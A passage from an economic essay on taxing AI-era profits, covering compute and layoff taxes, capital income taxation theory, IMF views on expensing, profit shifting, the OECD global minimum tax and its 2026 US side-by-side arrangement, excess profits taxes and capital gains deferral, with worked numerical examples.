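Some people who want to tax AI would tax computing power instead. A government can count chips or meter a data center without deciding whose job a program replaces, which solves the definition problem and much of the relabeling problem. But companies could still rent computing power abroad. To address this, a country could tax local companies on the AI services they buy, wherever the servers are, but that would tax a business input, which Diamond and Mirrlees advise against. Lawder reports a similar IMF warning about value-added taxes that don't fully credit businesses for what they buy, because the extra cost cascades through supply chains. A computing tax would also fall equally on a program that replaces clerks and one that helps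 chemists find drugs.

A layoff tax would avoid the question of what counts as AI. When a company dismisses someone, other taxpayers pay for that person's benefits, and the tax would make the company pay instead. De Mooij and his co-authors mention such a tax in a footnote but worry that it would lead companies to hire fewer people and become less productive.

### Whether to tax capital at all

There are also theoretical objections to the note's preferred alternative, higher taxes on capital in general. In the mid-1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately found that the best long-run tax on income from capital is zero, because the tax's effect compounds. If savings earn 5 percent and the government takes 30 percent of that, the saver keeps 3.5 percent. After one year, the saver has 1.4 percent less than without the tax. The loss grows to 35 percent after 30 years and 58 percent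 after 60. If people respond by saving much less, companies have less capital and workers earn lower wages.

This is the case in the formula above where *ε* for capital is infinite, which makes the best tax zero. Straub and Werning challenged the result in 2020. According to Acemoglu and his co-authors' summary of that work, if *ε* is not infinite, the government in this kind of model first builds up so much wealth that it no longer needs to tax capital or labor. No real government is close to having that much wealth. The theory therefore gives little support for taxing capital lightly and labor heavily, and de Mooij and his co-authors have fairly good grounds for saying that most economists now favor some tax on capital income.

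Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström, who reviewed the research on AI and taxation, accept that capital taxes may need adjusting but warn that very progressive taxes could weaken the incentive to work and slow growth.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood look further ahead, to AI that can do almost all work, and see two stages. At first, as wages shrink, governments can shift to taxing consumption, since people still do most of the spending. Later, AI systems may use a growing share of what the economy produces, such as new chips and power plants. A tax on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems, which means taxing capital.

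That sequence differs from the note's, which recommends higher taxes on capital now. The difference is smaller for rents than for ordinary returns. A consumption tax taxes monopoly profits when their owners spend them, but it doesn't reduce the reward for saving an extra dollar. A corporate tax with full expensing has much the same effect.

### Expensing in the October 2026 Fiscal Monitor

The IMF's latest *Fiscal Monitor*, its regular report on public finances, supports that kind of corporate tax. Lawder reports that the long-run capital stock could rise by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income developing countries, and that output could rise by 2.1 to 2.7 percent. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026) page quotes Rodrigo Valdés, who heads the department where de Mooij works, as saying that removing tax distortions "helps to ease the fiscal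 problems" by raising economic activity.

The output figures are almost exactly a third of the capital figures. A textbook model gives this ratio if capital earns a third of national income, and in that model more capital always raises wages. If the IMF used a similar model, its estimate rules out by assumption the problem that the 2024 note is about, which is capital replacing workers.

Expensing is therefore somewhat at odds with the concern about displacement in the note. Acemoglu and his co-authors put the best capital tax at 26.65 percent, so in their view expensing moves the United States in the wrong direction. They calculate that lower labor taxes would have raised employment much more than the capital tax cuts between 2000 and 2018. The *Fiscal Monitor*'s position is stronger if saving responds strongly to tax, or if governments use the revenue from rents to reduce taxes on workers.

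Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, opposes the American version outright. Batchelder estimates that it costs about $2 trillion more over ten years than deductions that roughly follow an asset's loss of value, a difference of almost 5 percent of federal income tax revenue. Batchelder also objects that expensing favors capital over labor and can make a loss-making investment profitable after tax if the company borrows. Governments can fix the borrowing problem by ending the deduction for interest, as the machine example in the previous section suggests. The cost is harder to address, especially for a government that also needs money for the unemployment benefits and retraining that the note recommends.

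### Which scenario looks likelier in late 2026

So far the labor market looks closer to business as usual than to the severe disruption in which an automation tax might help. In October 2026, Georgieva saw no apparent effect on jobs. Employers in Asia and the Pacific wanted fewer workers in the most exposed occupations but more workers who could use AI.

Georgieva's growth forecast is modest too, with AI adding perhaps half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, or about 5 percent in total. Even in the milder AI scenario in the 2024 note, output rises by about 17 percent in the long run. But effects on employment appear late, because companies need time to reorganize around a new technology, and Georgieva expects the nature of work to change faster. About 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies are exposed to AI, though these include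 jobs that AI makes more productive.

Georgieva's article doesn't mention an AI tax, and the IMF was still not proposing one in November. Employment is holding up, so this is consistent with the note's simulation, in which an automation tax lowers welfare when workers can change jobs fairly easily. If many workers in exposed occupations lose their jobs and can't move to others, then in the same simulation a temporary automation tax would be better than paying for their benefits with a tax on labor.

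## Corporate tax, excess profits and capital gains: the proposals and the evidence from practice

In the 2024 note, De Mooij and his co-authors mainly advise governments to collect more from general taxes on capital, with an automation tax only as a fallback. Their advice therefore depends heavily on whether governments can collect those taxes. They put the corporate income tax first because it works like a withholding tax. The company pays before the profit reaches its shareholders, so the government collects something even from foreigners, tax-exempt pension funds and people who never sell their shares.

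The weakness of taxing corporate profit is that a multinational can move its profit to another country, either on paper or by investing there instead. De Mooij has worked on measuring both responses.

### How much profit and investment move

In a 2020 review of research on tax avoidance, de Mooij, Sebastian Beer and Li Liu (Liu is also an author of the 2024 note) found that when a country's corporate tax rate is one percentage point lower, multinationals report about 1 percent more pretax profit there. The response seems to have grown over time. At that rate, if a government raised its tax from 25 to 30 percent, reported profits of 100 would fall to about 95. It would collect about 28.50, which is more than the 25 it collected before but well short of the 30 it would have collected if reported profits had not changed.

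Using tax returns from 16 countries, Claudio Agostini and co-authors estimate that a small increase in the corporate tax rate would raise revenue in every one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Tax Study Finds Small Rate Hikes Raise Revenue in 16 Countries* (2026). Brookings' *Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries* explains that this kind of estimate combines real changes in business activity with changes in what companies report. It is useful for predicting revenue but not for predicting how many factories will leave a country.

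In 2003, de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen compared 25 studies of foreign direct investment. On average, a tax rate one percentage point higher reduced foreign investment in a country by 3.3 percent, though the studies varied widely. The IMF returned to the question in October 2026, in a *World Economic Outlook* chapter on how one country's corporate tax affects others. According to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*, the chapter found that raising the rate by one point relative to other countries lowers foreign investment inflows by a total of about 0.5 percent of GDP over three years. For a country that normally receives 3 percent of GDP a year, that is between 5 and 6 percent of the inflow over those three years, so the two estimates are in roughly the same range. Both probably overstate the loss of factories and offices, because the statistics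 also count money that companies route through holding companies.

Investment in general may have become less sensitive to tax. *How does corporate taxation affect business investment?*, an OECD paper, finds that higher effective tax rates are still associated with lower investment, but much less strongly than before the global financial crisis. One possible reason is that companies got better at shifting profits on paper and so had less need to move real investment. If so, a crackdown on profit shifting could drive some of that investment away. The IMF chapter, by contrast, finds that stronger rules against avoidance protect revenue and support output.

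Corporate tax cuts also hurt other countries. International Tax Review's *The IMF's new paper on spillovers* quotes an older IMF estimate that a typical country loses 3.7 percent of its corporate tax base if all other countries cut their rates by one percentage point. According to the 2026 chapter, government borrowing to pay for a corporate tax cut also pushes up interest rates worldwide and crowds out investment abroad.

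### Wages that turn into profits

Governments rely on corporate tax more than they did in 1990, despite decades of falling rates, according to International Tax Review's *OECD countries 'more reliant on' corporate income tax revenue*. De Mooij and Nicodème's 2008 study of owners who report wages as profit offers a partial explanation. Using European data on new firms and their legal form, they found that lower corporate rates led many more business owners to incorporate, and they attributed roughly a tenth to a fifth of corporate tax revenue to this shift.

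Corporate tax receipts can look healthy while the government loses personal income tax revenue, because some of the money used to be taxed as personal income, usually at a higher rate. When a government raises its corporate rate, some owners go back to paying themselves wages, and the extra revenue appears under personal income tax. De Mooij's case for keeping the two rates close together is therefore stronger than corporate receipts alone suggest.

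### Pricing trade within a company

Most profit shifting depends on the prices that parts of a multinational charge each other. The arm's-length principle requires them to use the price that unrelated companies would agree on. This works reasonably well for steel or office space, which unrelated companies sell or rent to each other every day. But if an American developer transfers the rights to its best AI model to a subsidiary in Ireland, there is no similar sale to compare it with. Setting a low price then moves years of future profit to Ireland.

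In an interview when Christine Lagarde was head of the IMF, De Mooij told White that the way companies set such prices for intangible assets is "incomprehensible for an economist like me, even conceptually" (*The IMF seeks an alternative to the arm's-length principle*). He was most concerned about developing countries, which lose a lot of revenue and have few officials who can challenge a multinational's accountants.

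*Corporate Income Taxes under Pressure* (2021), which de Mooij edited with Alexander Klemm and Victoria Perry, weighs the alternatives. Under formula apportionment, countries divide a company's worldwide profit according to measures such as its sales, staff and assets in each place. This removes the need for internal prices but could shift much revenue between countries. A residual profit split is a compromise in which each country taxes a routine return on the company's activities there, and countries divide only the profit above that, perhaps according to sales.

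The most radical option is a destination-based cash flow tax, under which companies expense their investment and pay tax where their customers are. Moving a patent or a data center then saves no tax, because the customers do not move. De Mooij told White that this would end profit shifting completely, and that shareholders would most likely bear the tax. Companies can avoid AI taxes by running their models abroad, and a destination-based tax would solve that problem too. But exporters would need large refunds, the tax might break world trade rules if one country adopted it alone, and de Mooij thought it unlikely to be adopted soon. Governments chose a minimum tax instead. They are still looking for a way to tax digital companies where their users are, and Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that in October 2026 they asked the OECD for a plan for further work.

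### The global minimum tax

The minimum tax applies to multinationals with revenue above €750 million. They owe a top-up for each country where the tax they paid is less than 15 percent of their profit there.

A subsidiary that earns a profit of 100 and pays 5 in local tax has a rate of 5 percent, ten points below the 15 percent minimum. The rules exempt some profit based on payroll and tangible assets. If the exempt amount is 20, the top-up is 10 percent of the remaining 80, or 8, and the total tax is 13. A company that runs big data centers in the country can exempt quite a bit more than one that licenses software from a small office, which has almost nothing to exempt and pays close to the full 15 percent.

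The country where the subsidiary earns the profit, such as a tax haven, can collect the 8 through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the revenue can go to the parent company's country or, if that country doesn't collect it either, to other countries where the group operates.

In a 2023 paper that the 2024 note cites, Shafik Hebous and Michael Keen argue that a minimum tax can benefit even low-tax countries. In a simplified example, companies earn 30 units of profit in a high-tax country and move 1 unit to a haven for every percentage point of difference between the two tax rates. If each country sets the rate that maximizes its own revenue, the high-tax country charges 20 percent and the haven 10 percent. Companies then move 10 units of profit to the haven, which collects 1 unit in tax.

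A 15 percent minimum makes the haven less attractive, so the high-tax country's best rate rises to 22.5 percent. The haven attracts only 7.5 of profit but taxes it at 15 percent, so it collects 1.125. The high-tax country's revenue rises from 4 to about 5.06. In this example, the haven gains as long as the minimum is below 20 percent. The result depends on high-tax countries raising their rates in response, which they may not do.

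Some havens are collecting more. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, and that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals are leaving Guernsey. This is weak support for Hebous and Keen because the havens gain mainly by collecting top-up taxes that other countries would otherwise collect. Speck also quotes the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, who says a better test is whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

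### The 2026 arrangement for American companies

In January 2025 the United States withdrew from the agreement. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a "side-by-side" system, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). If a multinational's home country has acceptable minimum taxes on both domestic and foreign profits, other countries can't charge the group top-ups on profits earned elsewhere. American groups can use this exemption from 2026, according to Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*. They still owe domestic top-ups in every country that charges them.

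If the subsidiary in the example has an American parent, it still pays the 8 when the local government charges a domestic top-up. Otherwise, no country can collect it under the global rules. The United States taxes foreign profits under its own minimum, but it lets companies average high-tax and low-tax countries together, so tax paid in Germany can reduce the US minimum tax due on profit in a tax haven.

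Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the minimum corporate tax is weakest for the firms that de Mooij and his co-authors had most reason to worry about. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency, says in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* that the deal both waters down and preserves the minimum tax. That seems about right, since the domestic top-up taxes survive. They are also the part that costs the United States the most. *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, by Dyrda, Hong and colleagues (2026), presents a model in which top-ups that low-tax countries charge American subsidiaries reduce both output and tax revenue in the United States.

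The countries in the agreement will review the system by 2029. They will check whether companies have moved their headquarters to use the exemption, or moved profits to low-tax places that have no domestic top-up tax.

### What the minimum does to expensing and tax credits

The minimum tax mostly preserves the benefit of expensing. It is based on the profit in a company's accounts, which spread the cost of a machine over several years. A company that deducts the full cost at once therefore seems to pay too little tax for its profit. The rules correct for this by counting the postponed tax as already paid. For example, a company with an accounting profit of 100, an extra deduction of 60 and a tax rate of 15 percent pays 6 now and postpones 9, but is treated as having paid 15. For tangible assets and research, this applies however long the delay, but for most purchased software, the company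 must pay the postponed tax within five years.

The minimum tax sets a floor for the average tax rate, while the marginal rate on a new server can stay at zero. It therefore helps protect revenue from AI profits but does almost nothing about tax rules that favor labor-displacing equipment.

The effect of a tax credit depends on its type. In the example, the local tax of 5 might be a normal tax of 15 minus a research credit of 10. An ordinary credit lowers the company's rate to 5 percent and triggers the top-up of 8. If the government pays out any unused credit in cash within four years, the rules treat the credit as income, so the rate is 15 / 110, or 13.6 percent. Since January 2026, companies can count some ordinary credits as tax paid, up to 5.5 percent of payroll or of depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is greater. With a payroll of 100, that adds 5.5 to the tax of 5, and the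 top-up falls from 8 to 3.60. Governments can therefore still use credits to compete, within limits, for research labs and data centers.

### Taxing excess profits

De Mooij and his co-authors also suggest a supplementary tax on excess profits. One way to exempt the normal return is to give companies a yearly deduction for it. For the machine that cost 100 and brought in 120 a year later, the company would deduct the 100 and another 5 for the normal return, leaving 15. A 25 percent tax on that is 3.75, worth 3.57 today, the same amount the government collects under expensing. If the machine brought in only 105, the company would owe nothing, so the tax doesn't discourage a break-even investment.

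They want the tax to apply to every industry. If AI gives a few firms lasting market power, some of the profits may go to chip designers, cloud companies or retailers that use AI well. A tax on "AI companies" would miss those profits and bring back the problem of defining AI. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both floated proposals that would raise taxes on companies that benefit from AI.

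The case for international coordination follows from research on profit shifting. Excess profits often come from patents, software and brands, which are the easiest assets to move on paper. If one country adds a 10 percent surtax, companies will book more of those profits elsewhere. Hebous, Dinar Prihardini and Nate Vernon estimated in 2022 that a 10 percent tax on the worldwide excess profits of multinationals would raise global corporate tax revenue by about 16 percent. Taxing worldwide profit leaves a company little to gain from moving it between subsidiaries, but governments would have to agree on how to divide the revenue.

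Most past excess profits taxes were wartime measures. Britain and the United States used them in both world wars, and the United States used one again during the Korean War. They raised a lot of money quickly, but rates reached 95 percent in the United States and 100 percent in Britain, which left companies little reason to control costs. At those rates, wasting a dollar reduced a company's after-tax profit by five cents or nothing. A permanent surtax of 10 or 20 percent would weaken the incentive to control costs much less.

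The normal return is harder to measure. In the Second World War, American companies could calculate it as a percentage of their invested capital or as their average prewar profit. In 2022 the European Union used only past profit, requiring energy companies to pay at least 33 percent of profits above 120 percent of their 2018–2021 average. That method is quick to apply to an oil company, but it would count the entire first profit of an AI developer that had lost money for years as excess.

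Using invested capital is better, but company accounts often leave out money spent on research, so the capital looks too small and the profit too large. Investors also fund many AI companies that fail, and the high profits of the survivors partly reward that risk. A fair tax would let companies carry losses forward with interest and give some credit for research they did before the tax existed. Otherwise the government would tax gains without sharing in losses, and the claim that the tax doesn't discourage investment would no longer hold.

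### Capital gains

Much of the gain from AI may reach shareholders through higher share prices rather than dividends. Most countries tax this increase only when the owner sells, and the delay works like an interest-free loan from the government.

An investor who puts 100 into shares that grow by 5 percent a year has 265 after 20 years. A 25 percent tax on the gain of 165 leaves 224, the same as if the shares had grown by 4.1 percent a year untaxed. The tax has taken about 18 percent of the yearly return, not 25 percent. The effective rate falls the longer the investor holds the shares and the faster they grow.

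| Growth per year | Years held | Value of 100 before tax | After 25% tax on sale | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 105 | 103.75 | 25% |
| 5% | 20 | 265 | 224 | 18% |
| 5% | 40 | 704 | 553 | 13% |
| 20% | 20 | 3,834 | 2,900 | 8% |

The last row is the relevant one for AI. The early owners of a very successful company have the lowest effective tax rate, even though they pay the same 25 percent as everyone else when they sell.

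In the United States the rate can be zero for someone who never sells, because the income tax on the gain disappears at death. A founder who needs cash can borrow against the shares, keep them for life and leave them to children, who can sell them and repay the loan. Estate tax may still apply to very large fortunes. De Mooij and his co-authors also note that some countries exempt gains or tax them less after a few years, which makes waiting to sell more advantageous.

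The main objection to raising the capital gains tax rate alone is that people can avoid the tax by not selling. It then brings in less than expected and keeps money tied up in old investments. Taxing gains every year would remove the incentive to wait, but it requires valuing unlisted companies every year, and some founders would have to sell shares to pay. Governments could instead charge interest on the postponed tax at sale, or treat death as a sale, as Canada does. Ending the American exemption at death looks like the easiest of these reforms to defend, since executors often need to value the shares anyway.

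Higher taxes on investors also depend on governments knowing what people own abroad. Under automatic information exchange, banks report foreigners' accounts to the local tax authority, which passes the data to the account holder's home country. De Mooij and his co-authors say this has already reduced offshore evasion and that AI could help officials use the data. But information exchange can't help governments collect tax on gains that aren't yet taxable. Better tax administration in general could raise a lot of revenue. Lawder reports an IMF finding that countries about two-thirds of the way up a ranking of tax administrations collect 1.7 percentage points of GDP more than those a third of the way up.

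### Whether receipts have followed profits

American companies' pretax profits rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). At the federal rate of 21 percent, a tax on that increase would raise about $250 billion. The government has almost certainly collected much less so far, partly because of expensing and because some of the profits belong to businesses that don't pay corporate tax.

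Suppose a cloud company buys chips for 100 from a designer that makes a profit of 60 on them. At a 21% tax rate, the designer owes 12.60. The cloud company deducts the full 100 immediately and saves 21, so the government collects 8.40 less this year. In its accounts, however, the cloud company spreads the cost over five years and records an expense of only 20 this year. Together, the two companies therefore report 40 more in profit but pay less tax.

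Corporate tax receipts fell from about $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $450 billion in fiscal 2025, when the new expensing law began to apply. The fall came before most of the recent jump in profits, so it doesn't show how much of that jump the government will eventually tax. A cloud company that deducts the full cost of its chips upfront has no deductions left on them in later years, so if the chips earn a large profit, the government taxes it then. Receipts should catch up when spending on data centers stops growing so fast, unless the investments disappoint or companies report the profits abroad. Ireland, where many American technology companies book profits, is already using a corporate tax windfall to pay for tax cuts.

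The United States can't easily wait if wages fall first. Wenger (2026) points out in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labor bring in two-thirds of federal revenue. Those receipts would drop as soon as people lost their jobs.
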